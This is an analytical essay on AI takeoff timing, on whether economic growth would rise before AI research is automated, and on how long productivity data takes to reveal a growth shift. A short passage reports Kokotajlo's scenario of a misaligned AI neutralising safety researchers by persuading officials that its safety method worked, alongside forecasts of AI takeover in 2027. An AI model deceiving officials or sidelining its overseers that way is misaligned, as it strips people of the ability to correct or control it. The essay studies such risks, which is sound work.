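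The moderate part comes from examining each part of the feedback loop. More capable AI seems to supply much more research labour than Davidson expected, since the apparent gain in labour came with only about two years' worth of progress on the index. Each increase in research effort also seems to improve AI a bit more than before. The evidence is weakest on whether labour can keep raising research effort when the chip supply doesn't keep up.

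A twofold acceleration with no change in the growth of training compute counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps. Davidson finds it more plausible that a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace, and we can't tell from a twofold acceleration whether that would happen. If it did, T would be much longer, since even at five times today's pace, ten years' worth of progress would take at least two years. And if Tadepalli is right that the supply of chips for experiments has also grown faster than usual, recent progress is even weaker evidence of what labour could do without the extra chips.

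METR's findings also don't show how AI would get from superhuman research to superhuman ability at everything else. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long takeoff usually see this step as the obstacle, for example because it requires collecting data from other fields. In the AI Futures Model, top-expert AI is another milestone of AI research, so faster research brings it closer almost automatically. METR's findings give people who rejected that assumption before November no reason to accept it now.

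In the model, however, an early start and a short T tend to go together. In the December 2025 simulations, 35% of runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027 had doublings that sped up more sharply than in AI 2027, compared with 17% of all runs. Some inputs increase the benefit of automation both before and after month zero. When the forecasters keep only runs with fast progress today, they probably also select runs with a short T.

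Their November probabilities also suggest that the gap could be short. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives no earlier than the start of 2027, top-expert AI can arrive before 2028 only by following within a year. The forecasters must therefore give at least a 35–65% chance that it does. Superintelligence would take longer to reach, so this is not the probability that T is under a year.

Kokotajlo had doubts about the connection even in December 2025. If AI research took many more years to automate, companies would have built up vast computing power by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. By the same reasoning, a start in 2027 would leave AI researchers with fewer chips at month zero and could lengthen T.

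The December figures therefore remain the better basis for T. They give at least a 30% chance that it is less than a year and a 60% chance that it is less than three. The new evidence justifies raising both probabilities somewhat, but it moves the start date much more. All these numbers assume that decisive capability means superintelligence. Paul Christiano, whose talks and interview Mowshowitz summarises, sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months of November 2026, or between May and November 2027. Since most of the new forecasts also put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, decisive capability could arrive with automated research or even before it.

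## Would economic growth rise before or after AI research is automated?

If decisive capability could arrive in 2027, economic data can warn of it only if AI starts to raise growth soon. Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about whether growth will accelerate before AI becomes that dangerous. Their arguments and economists' later models depend heavily on how quickly businesses adopt new AI systems.

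### Christiano's four-year doubling

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a technology first, because it is easier to build. He thought an AI slightly weaker than an incredibly intelligent one would therefore come first and make the economy grow almost as fast. So he expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

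Output must grow 19% a year to double in four years. The research group AI Impacts gives a fuller version of the forecast, in which output also doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Growth would then be about 9% a year for a period before it reached 41%. The period of 9% growth is more useful as a warning, because that is already three times the usual rate.

Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could grow quickly from a tiny base and have no major economic effect until it was almost transformative. A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output then triples every year, world output first doubles within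 a year when AI output goes from 100% of human output to 300%.

The table shows how fast world output grows in the years before that point if human output stays constant. It also includes a faster case, in which AI output grows fivefold a year.

| Year | AI output triples each year | AI output grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the doubling year | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three years before | 7% | 1% |
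| Two years before | 20% | 5% |
| One year before | 50% | 25% |
| Doubling year | 100% | 100% |

In the tripling case, output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so Christiano's forecast narrowly comes true. In the fivefold case, output rises by only a third over those years and the forecast fails. But growth of 5% followed by 25% would be conspicuous, so a takeoff can be fast by Christiano's definition and still show up in economic data beforehand.

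The reply raises the estimated chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with most of that probability close to the boundary. It also gives several reasons takeoff might be slower than the arithmetic implies. People and AI working together should produce more than they would separately, which makes AI valuable earlier. Factories and computers will multiply more slowly than AI labour, and investment in AI may no longer be rising so quickly by then.

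The same reply concedes that although few people work on AI research, most AI systems might, because AI labour can easily switch jobs and wages in AI research are very high. If companies put half of their AI labour into AI research, progress could speed up noticeably once that labour was equivalent to millions of people, long before it was equivalent to billions. Ten million workers are about 0.3% of the world's workforce. If AI were producing that share of human output and tripled in a year, it would add only about 0.6 percentage points to growth. It would need about five more years at the same pace to match human output. Valuing AI researchers at their high wages would make their contribution look larger, but probably not large enough to close that gap.

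Short timelines are also a problem for Christiano's forecast that output will double over four years before it first doubles within one. If output first doubled within a year in 2031, the four-year doubling would have to begin by the start of 2027. Christiano's more recent view that an AI takeover is possible in 2027 is hard to reconcile with a four-year doubling happening first.

### Why power might shift before growth does

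Kokotajlo observes that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of better AI. Each requires certain capabilities and follows them after some delay. Anyone who expects growth to give a warning has to explain why the capabilities needed for growth would come early enough, or why their effects would arrive faster.

Growth won't rise until AI is cheap and slow-moving firms have adopted it, but AI might gain decisive influence before then. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a misaligned AI only needs to neutralise its opponents, who might be a small group of safety researchers. It could do this by persuading officials that the method used to make it safe had worked, which many respected people would probably already be saying. In another scenario, AI research tools improve so quickly that by the time one generation has raised growth, a later one has already caused the point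 of no return.

Suppose AI is profitable and everyone is alarmed about it, but new technology takes years to spread. Research then suddenly accelerates, and world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. People had plenty of other warnings in this case, but none from growth data. Kokotajlo also describes the reverse, in which a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It gains decisive influence but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano forecast, but this happens too late to serve as a warning.

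These scenarios show that the two dates can differ, but not how likely each order is, and Kokotajlo says the arguments aren't conclusive. Better AI would bring both dates forward, so they should be correlated. Christiano has replied that AI products can have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, which might let firms deploy each version in the months or years before a much better one appears.

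That reply is convincing for software, because an AI company can give customers a new model on the day it decides to release it. The reply is less convincing for what customers have to do afterwards, and most of the dispute is about how long that takes.

### GATE makes growth rise early

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025) calculates how output grows if firms use AI as soon as it becomes good enough. In the model, investment pays for chips and for hardware and software research, which together increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each task. This raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

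A hypothetical planner decides how much to invest at each date, with the aim of maximising the value of people's consumption over time. Chips and other equipment cost more to expand quickly than slowly, and tasks that AI cannot do hold back the value of the others. Even so, growth takes off long before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report the results:

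| Version of GATE | Share of tasks that AI can do | Annual growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | Above 20% |
| Default | 50–70% | Above 30% |
| With three extra obstacles | 40% | 12% |
| With three extra obstacles | About 100% | Above 30% |

The extra obstacles are that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors don't know how much work AI will eventually be able to do, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Together they slow growth considerably, but growth of 12% would still match the fastest in East Asia during the 20th century.

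Growth gets so high because AI workers can multiply much faster than people. A country normally has to wait two decades for a larger generation of workers to grow up, while a company can add AI workers by buying chips or making its software more efficient.

Taken literally, GATE implies a very negative s unless AI research becomes fully automated while AI can still do only a small share of other work. But the default version also gives 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. Real investors have to worry about regulation and rivals profiting from their research, and they can't foresee the results as the planner can.

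GATE leaves out the time new technology takes to spread and the robots needed for manual work, so it makes growth respond too early. Growth also responds too early in Davidson's 2023 simulations, where it tripled five years before full automation.

GATE also rules out the case in which economic data is least likely to give warning, where AI improves inside a few data centres while the economy carries on as usual. Potlogea and Ho point out that software in the model can become many times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy also grows by more than 1,000% a year. GATE therefore provides evidence about how strongly output responds to widely used AI, but little about whether output responds before a software explosion.

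### When AI research and the economy feed each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research can make research in other fields more productive. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

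Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. The condition is easiest to see with a single technology, A. Suppose a 1% improvement in A increases research effort by τ% through automation and by ε% through higher output. Diminishing returns mean that each 1% improvement also makes the next one β% harder. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

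A^(τ + ε − β)

so it rises over time if

τ + ε > β

This is the same comparison that decided whether a software explosion accelerates, with the economy now adding a second source of research effort.

Several technologies together can make growth explode even if none of them could alone. In an invented example, software growth of 1% leads to a further 0.8% of software growth through its own loop. That loop dies out by itself, but it multiplies any outside push by 5, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Chips have a weaker loop that multiplies a push by 2. Each 1% of software growth also gives chips a push of 0.5%, and each 1% of chip growth gives software a push of 0.3%. A 1% rise in software growth then leads to 1% more chip growth (0.5 × 2), which leads to 1.5% more software growth (0.3 × 5). Each trip around this larger loop adds more growth than the one before, so growth explodes. If the push from software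 to chips were only 0.1%, the first trip would add just 0.3% to software growth, and growth would settle down.

The example helps explain why, in the paper's simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this explosion if automation spreads quickly enough.

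If growth becomes infinite after six years, the growth shift would come sooner. In the simplest curve that reaches infinity on that schedule, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining. Growth that starts at 3% would reach 3.6% after one year, 4.5% after two, 6% after three and 18% after five. AI would be adding one full percentage point after 18 months. This is only a rough guide, because the simulation need not follow that curve, but it shows that growth can look unremarkable for the first year or two of an explosion.

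It also assumes that the other 5% is automated at the outset. If hospitals and factories take several years to automate it, economic growth accelerates later, and AI companies can keep improving their software in the meantime.

### Work that AI cannot do

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate that even if AI made all software work infinitely productive, GDP would rise by only about 2%, and by less than 1% under their preferred assumptions. There would still be a shortage of other workers, such as nurses and electricians.

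They call the remaining tasks weak links. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share w of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − w))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, here measures how well some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. They estimate that infinite productivity in a third of GDP, roughly what employers now pay for cognitive work, would raise output by 18%.

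This is a limit on the level of output, so the effect on growth depends on how quickly the gain arrives. The table spreads the same gain over three years or ten, for several values of σ. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61.

| σ | Total gain in output | Extra annual growth over three years | Extra annual growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 6 points | 2 points |
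| 0.5 | 50% | 14 points | 4 points |
| 0.61 | 87% | 23 points | 6 points |

Even if weak links strongly limit growth, automating all cognitive work within three years would cause a very visible jump in it. Weak links alone don't rule out a warning. They become a serious obstacle to one when AI automates software and AI research long before most other cognitive work, because the resulting economic gain of 1% or 2%, spread over a year or two, would be hard to see in the data.

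Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation over time, with new ideas leading to more automation, which leads to more new ideas. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

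The results are preliminary, and the historical rate of automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic. A larger problem for dating s is that both versions rely on past rates of improvement. In the fast version, machines get better at a task about 9.5% a year faster than people do, while effective compute for AI has been growing tenfold a year. These figures aren't directly comparable, because ten times the effective compute doesn't make an AI ten times as useful, but past automation with tractors and office computers may still be a poor guide to the speed of AI.

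### How long does adoption take?

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, distinguish what AI can do from what people use it for. Their working paper for the Anthropic Institute covers the United States up to 2030. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, or 32% if firms are weighted by size. These figures exaggerate adoption, because a firm that uses AI may use it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026, AI could affect about 14% of all work, but people were using it for only a tenth of that, or about 1.4% of all work.

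They then work out three scenarios, without saying how likely each one is:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%. In these scenarios, the productivity gain is roughly proportional to the share of work done with AI, so slow adoption can hide how capable AI is. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it for only 20% of the work it could affect, the gain would be about a third of the gain in that scenario.

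The scenarios also imply a deployment lag. AI could already affect 14% of work in mid-2026, but it doesn't do about that much work until nearly four years later in the substantial scenario, and a little over two years later in the extreme scenario. By contrast, AI took on about a quarter of Anthropic's research in five months.

These lags come from assumed adoption rates. Korinek and colleagues note that people have taken up language models unusually quickly, whereas earlier technologies often spread much more slowly. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median estimate was that people would use AI for 40% of the work it could do by 2030, the same figure as in the substantial scenario. The survey is better evidence of public expectations than of what firms will do.

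The formulas behind the three scenarios can be used to estimate how much AI adds to growth before 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI is adding about one percentage point to annual growth by the end of 2026 and about four points during 2027. In the substantial scenario, it adds about one point during 2027. In the modest scenario, it is still adding less than half a point in 2030. So if AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, growth rises shortly before that in the extreme and substantial scenarios and well after it in the modest one.

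None of these scenarios includes a software explosion. Research still depends on physical tasks, so even in the extreme scenario AI increases the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Anton Korinek and colleagues call their estimates of AI's effect on innovation a probable lower bound. Korinek also co-wrote the paper that found infinite growth within six years, which shows how much the results depend on which feedback loops a model includes.

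### Why great AI might not mean great growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes.
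- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

If AI makes a service very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it, and its growth then counts for less in GDP. A service that grows by 50% a year adds five percentage points to GDP growth if it makes up 10% of spending, but only one if its share falls to 2%.

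Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about the level of income before guessing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, while growth of 16.6% a year multiplies it by ten. They have bet that American GDP per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033.

Growth could give an economic warning without reaching double digits. A rise from 2% to 4% would be a major change, and Moll and Imas regard a larger one as reasonable, though they expect it to be gradual. If growth climbed in a straight line from 2% and averaged 4.5% over 15 years, it would be one percentage point above its starting rate after three years, around late 2029. Their position is therefore compatible with a growth shift this decade, but the shift would probably come after month zero if current forecasts for AI research are right.

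A more pessimistic argument comes from history. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that earlier technologies such as computers and the internet transformed living standards, and many also helped researchers, yet none seems to have changed America's long-run growth rate. The country may have needed the whole series of inventions just to keep growing at 2%. AI could likewise replace older sources of growth as they run out. Growth would then be higher than it would have been without AI, but the published rate would not change.

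This argument weakens once AI can do most work, because no earlier technology could replace the people who invented the next one. It is more persuasive for the period just before month zero, when AI resembles a very good tool.

New technology can lower measured output at first. Steam power, electricity and computers all required expensive changes in how firms worked. If firms spend 1% of their employees' time redesigning jobs around AI, and statisticians don't count that work as investment, measured output could be up to 1% lower for the time being. That would cancel a one-point gain from AI elsewhere. Later, when the new methods start to raise output, growth gets an extra boost.

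National accounts also miss some investment in AI. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that companies often record the cost of training models or refining data as an ordinary expense. GDP can therefore understate AI's wider effect on productivity, even as spending on data centres inflates AI's immediate contribution to GDP.

### What if companies keep the best AI for themselves?

Even when customers are eager to use a model, an AI company can limit adoption by not selling it, or by selling it but reserving most of the company's chips for research. These two choices have very different economic effects.

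Once software is improving quickly, reserving chips for AI research delays economic growth by only a fairly short time. On the earlier estimate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. If each did work worth $100,000 a year, selling all of it would add about $2 trillion, or 2% of world output. Keeping half for research would cut the gain to 1%, but one more doubling of software efficiency would bring it back to 2%. Keeping nine tenths would take a little over three doublings to offset, which is a delay of a few months if software efficiency doubles every month or two. The dollar figures are only illustrative, because the workforce estimate is very rough and wages would fall as AI labour became abundant.

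Companies have a strong reason to reserve chips for their own use at this point. If an extra AI researcher speeds up the next breakthrough, using it internally may be worth more than renting it to an insurance company. OpenAI's rapidly growing internal use of coding models fits this explanation, though its figures cover only computing power used for research, so they don't show whether customers got less.

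Holding back the model could delay growth for much longer, because the wider economy would get nothing from it, however efficient it became. This could happen in Kokotajlo's cold war between superpowers, or if a company feared that rivals would copy a model or criminals would misuse it. If a company released each model six months after first using it internally, and software doubled every two months, the public would always be three doublings behind the company.

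AI companies need revenue and investors to pay for chips, so a company that kept its AI secret for long and sold nothing would find it hard to buy more. It could also lose customers to a competitor with a slightly weaker model. In most cases, these pressures should keep useful AI on the market before month zero. They would weaken if a government funded the company, or if the company expected a software explosion to give it a decisive advantage within months.

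### A range for the growth shift

Almost any use of AI raises output a little, so the growth shift needs a minimum size for its start date, s, to be useful. Here, s is the date when using AI first adds about one percentage point to annual growth. Spending on new data centres doesn't count, though it could raise growth earlier.

The next table assumes that AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, in line with the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts.

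| Basis for the estimate | AI use adds one point to growth | s, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scenario | End of 2026 | −12 |
| Substantial scenario | Mid-2027 | −6 |
| Simple curve to infinite growth in six years | Mid-2029 | +18 |
| Gradual rise to fit Moll and Imas's baseline | Late 2029 | About +21 |
| Modest scenario | After 2030 | More than +24 |

The two negative values depend on firms adopting AI very quickly from now on. The modest scenario is hard to reconcile with fully automated AI research in 2027, because AI in that scenario can affect only a fifth of all work in 2030. Both could happen only if regulation were unusually strict or developers refused for a long time to release their best systems. It is more likely that firms will reorganise slowly and developers will withhold some new models, both of which push s later.

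A reasonable range is therefore from 12 months before month zero to 24 months after it, most likely 6 to 12 months after. This range is a judgement, since no model combines realistic adoption with a software explosion. It also depends on when AI research is automated. If that is delayed until the end of 2030 while businesses keep adopting AI at the same pace, they have three more years to put weaker systems to use. The first two estimates in the table then become −48 and −42 months, and the one based on Moll and Imas becomes about −15. The estimate from the six-year curve stays at +18, because that curve starts when software research becomes fully automated.

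## How many quarters of data reveal faster growth?

When AI starts to add a percentage point to annual growth, official figures will include the extra output from the start, but nobody will be able to distinguish it from ordinary variation. American labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Productivity up 0.3 percent in first quarter 2026* (2026). Because one point is small next to such swings, q, the wait for enough data, is usually the larger part of the detection delay.

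The calculations below use productivity because economists have studied its past shifts in detail. GDP would probably give similar results, since output in the same businesses has varied about as much as productivity since 2021.

### Keeping score

A standard tool for this job is the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. An analyst chooses a normal growth rate μ, a size of shift δ to look for, and a figure for the noise, σ, which is the standard deviation of quarterly growth around its average. Each new quarter's growth, x, then gets a score:

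z = (δ/σ²) × (x − μ − δ/2)

If the noise follows a bell curve, the score z is the logarithm of how many times more likely that quarter's figure is after the shift than before it. The score is positive when growth is closer to the new rate than to the old one. The analyst adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

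Suppose normal growth is 2%, the analyst is looking for a rise of three percentage points, and σ is 2.5. A quarter with 7% growth adds 1.7 to the total. If growth is 1% the next quarter, the total drops to 0.5, and a third quarter at 6% brings it back to 1.7. It takes a run of strong quarters to establish that growth has risen.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. If the analyst sets it at ln(F), the natural logarithm of F, false alarms come at least F quarters apart on average, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains. After a real shift, the total climbs by an average of δ²/2σ² per quarter, so it reaches the threshold after about

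q = ln(F) × 2σ²/δ²

quarters. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the same result in a more general form. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field, Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the test's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are very rare. A cleverer test on the same series would therefore not help much.

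With σ = 2.5 and F = 100 (one false alarm every 25 years), a one-point shift takes about 58 quarters, or more than 14 years, to detect. A three-point shift takes about six quarters and a ten-point shift takes one. Detection time is inversely proportional to δ², so a shift half as big takes four times as long to detect.

The figure of 2.5 is close to the recent standard deviation of productivity growth, which was 2.7 points over the 21 quarters from the start of 2021 to early 2026. Including 2020 raises it to 4.9, while the calm years from 2017 to 2019 give 1.7, calculated from BLS's *Labor productivity, output, and hours worked indexes, nonfarm business*. Because the delay grows with the square of the standard deviation, detecting a one-point shift could take from 27 to 221 quarters, depending on the period used.

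The formula also greatly overstates the delay for small shifts at F = 100. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that the theory behind the formula holds in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare. With a threshold of ln(100), an analyst looking for a one-point shift gets a false alarm about once in 500 years, rather than the intended once in 25. The analyst can therefore lower the threshold considerably and detect the shift sooner without exceeding the intended rate of false alarms. The last column of the table applies a standard correction for this.

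| Rise in annual growth | Formula, σ = 2.5 | Formula, σ = 2.7 | Corrected threshold, σ = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 58 quarters | 67 quarters | 21 quarters |
| 2 points | 14 | 17 | 9 |
| 3 points | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 points | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correction cuts the time needed to detect a one-point shift by more than two thirds, to about five years. It makes little difference for shifts of five points or more, which are detectable within a few quarters with or without it.

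### How real data depart from the formula

The formula assumes that each quarter's noise is independent of the last. In the 21 quarters behind the figure of 2.7, the correlation between one quarter's growth and the next was about 0.3. If that were the true value, it would multiply the effective variance, and so the delay, by about 1.9. The sample is too short to estimate the correlation precisely, but the business cycle is a reason to expect some. Productivity growth typically falls as a recession begins and rises in the recovery, so four good quarters in a row may have one temporary cause.

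The analyst also has to guess the size of the shift in advance. A test designed for a three-point shift responds poorly to a true shift of one point, because growth stays closer to the old rate than to the assumed new one and the running total keeps drifting back to zero. A test designed for one point will detect a three-point shift, but in about 13 quarters instead of seven. Running tests for several sizes at once avoids relying on a single guess but produces more false alarms.

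AI's contribution to growth would probably keep rising rather than jump once and stay constant. Suppose AI is adding one percentage point when the growth shift begins, and its contribution rises by another point each year. With σ = 2.7 and a threshold of ln(100), detection takes about 11 quarters, provided the analyst scores each quarter against roughly the right growth path. If the contribution rises by three points a year, close to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, detection takes about six quarters. Both times are far shorter than the 67 quarters needed to detect a single one-point step, because the later quarters, when AI's contribution is larger, provide most of the evidence. The first few quarters provide almost none, so an early start to a gradual rise gives less warning than it might seem to.

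### How long economists took in the 1970s and 1990s

American productivity has gone through two well-studied shifts since the Second World War. It grew by almost 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% until 1995, and by about 3% again in the decade after that. Few people saw either change at the time, though both are obvious in hindsight.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2007) examines how economists' views changed during the two episodes. The 2004 working-paper version collects the estimates of trend growth that official bodies and forecasters published at the time. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Economists therefore needed about five years to recognize how much growth had slowed.

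The acceleration of the 1990s followed much the same pattern:

| Estimate of trend growth, published early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Economists now usually date the acceleration to the middle of the decade, so the big upward revisions came four or five years late.

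A simple rule reproduces these estimates well. Each year, it moves the existing estimate of trend productivity growth 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth figure. This is a form of the Kalman filter, a method for separating a slowly changing trend from noise. Someone who began with an estimate of 1.5% and then saw growth of 3% every year would raise the estimate to only 2.2% after five years. This slow adjustment is reasonable because most one-year surprises turn out to be noise. A more responsive version of the rule fluctuated more than the forecasters' estimates did.

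The rule matches the forecasters only if it uses the numbers they had at the time. In early 1997, official data put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7%, which showed a slowdown even though the acceleration had started. Revisions raised that figure to 1.3% a year later and to 2.5% by early 1999. In late 1999, statisticians changed how they measured output, which raised growth rates for earlier years as well. Professional forecasters attributed about 0.2 points of the jump in their trend estimates in 2000 to that change.

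How does the formula compare with these delays? Both shifts were about 1.5 points. The noise was 4.2 points before the slowdown and 3.0 between the two shifts, according to Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*. With F = 100 again, the results are:

| Delay | 1970s slowdown | 1990s acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 72 quarters | 37 quarters |
| Formula with corrected threshold | 21 quarters | 15 quarters |
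| Economists at the time | About 20 quarters | 16 to 20 quarters |

The uncorrected formula is far too pessimistic, while the corrected version comes surprisingly close. Some of that closeness must be luck, because economists had evidence besides productivity, never agreed on a rate of false alarms, and were held back in the 1990s by data revisions, which don't affect the test. Still, two episodes 25 years apart both suggest that a shift of one or two points takes years to recognise.

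### Can more data series shorten the wait?

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, built a model that detects changes in trend growth better than their colleagues had. Growth theory implies that output, consumer spending and pay, each divided by hours worked, should share a long-run trend. Their short-run noise partly differs, so a movement common to all three is more likely to reflect a change in that trend. The model lets the trend switch between a fast and a slow rate, and calculates the probability of each. It also uses hours worked to filter out the business cycle.

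With data up to the end of 1998, the model gave a 69% probability that the economy had returned to fast growth. One more quarter of data raised this above 90%, and it passed 95% at the end of 1999. Without data on pay and consumer spending, the model's results were still inconclusive in 2002. *Tracking the new economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2007) concludes that the full method would have signalled the change by 1999, roughly six quarters after it happened.

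Six quarters is impressive for a shift of 1.5 points, but it depends partly on the starting date. Kahn and Rich place the switch in 1997. Counting from the beginning of 1996, when productivity growth picked up, the delay is about three years. They also designed the model after both shifts were known, and the 2003 version used revised data. In a 2006 follow-up, *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, they ran the model on data as published each August instead of revised data. The probability of fast growth rose clearly in 1998, and by 1999 it almost matched the estimate made with hindsight.

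Because the model reacted quickly, it also gave false alarms. Its estimated probability of a return to fast growth was 72% in 1977, 82% in 1986 and 67% in 1992, but later data lowered all three estimates to 10% or less. False alarms tended to come during recoveries, when productivity really was growing faster but nobody could yet know whether the faster growth would last.

The 2005 warning is harder to classify. That summer the model began to signal a return to slow growth, mainly because pay was rising slowly. Statisticians then revised pay growth upwards, the signal faded, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the fast trend was intact. But the original warning was probably right. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* dates the revival to 1997–2005, and productivity grew by only 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019.

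Pay data might also be less useful for detecting an AI boom. Pay contributed the most to identifying past shifts, but if AI replaces workers, productivity can rise without pay keeping up. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.4% and hourly pay, after inflation, by 0.7%. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the December edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). One year of data proves little about AI, but a model that assumes pay and productivity move together could classify an AI boom as noise.

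### The wait for publication

The publication delay, p in the warning rule, is about one month for GDP and slightly longer for productivity. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) released its first estimate of third-quarter GDP 29 days after the quarter ended, in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first productivity figure came out on 5 November, 36 days after the quarter ended, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges More Than Expected In Q3* (2026).

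A government shutdown can lengthen the one-month delay. After the shutdown in autumn 2025, BEA (2025) cancelled its usual first estimate for the third quarter and released an initial figure on 23 December, 12 weeks after the quarter ended. BLS released the productivity figure in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) on 8 January, 100 days after the quarter ended.

First estimates are also rough. BEA first put GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%. Less than a month later, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised the estimate to 4.3%. Estimated productivity growth for the same quarter rose from 3.6% to 4.9%. These revisions are about as large as the one-point shift an analyst might be looking for, so the first release is useful mainly for detecting much larger changes.

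If growth jumps by ten points at the start of a quarter, published GDP can show it about four months later. A jump in the middle of a quarter raises that quarter's average by less, so the wait could be closer to six months. Under the corrected threshold, a sudden three-point rise takes about 16 months to detect (five quarters of data plus a month for publication). A one-point rise takes more than five years.

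### Was it AI?

Even a correct alarm shows only that growth has changed, not why. In the second quarter of 2020, American productivity grew at an annual rate of 20.9%. A cumulative-sum test set to detect a ten-point rise would have raised the alarm on that figure alone. Productivity rose because the pandemic reduced hours worked even more than output.

After economists agreed that growth had risen in the 1990s, they kept arguing about why. Robert Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle and much of the rest to the industries that make information technology. In 2002, three years after Kahn and Rich's model would have detected the shift, Kevin Stiroh found that gains had spread to other industries that invested in computers. The difference was important because a boom confined to computer makers might end when their own progress slowed.

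To separate such explanations, economists need to know which industries improved and what they had invested in. Kahn and Rich point out that studies of this kind use annual data and come with long delays. Comparing industries also adds noise. If growth in AI-heavy industries and in the rest of the economy were equally noisy and uncorrelated, the gap between them would have twice the variance of either, so a shift of a given size would take twice as long to confirm. Shocks that hit both groups cancel out of the gap, but a single industry is usually noisier than the whole economy.

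The answer can also depend on the starting date. Between the first quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, productivity grew by about 1.3% a year. Measured from the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, the rate is 2.6%. But 2022 was an unusually bad year for productivity, and some rebound was likely even without AI, so the higher rate doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT started a productivity boom.

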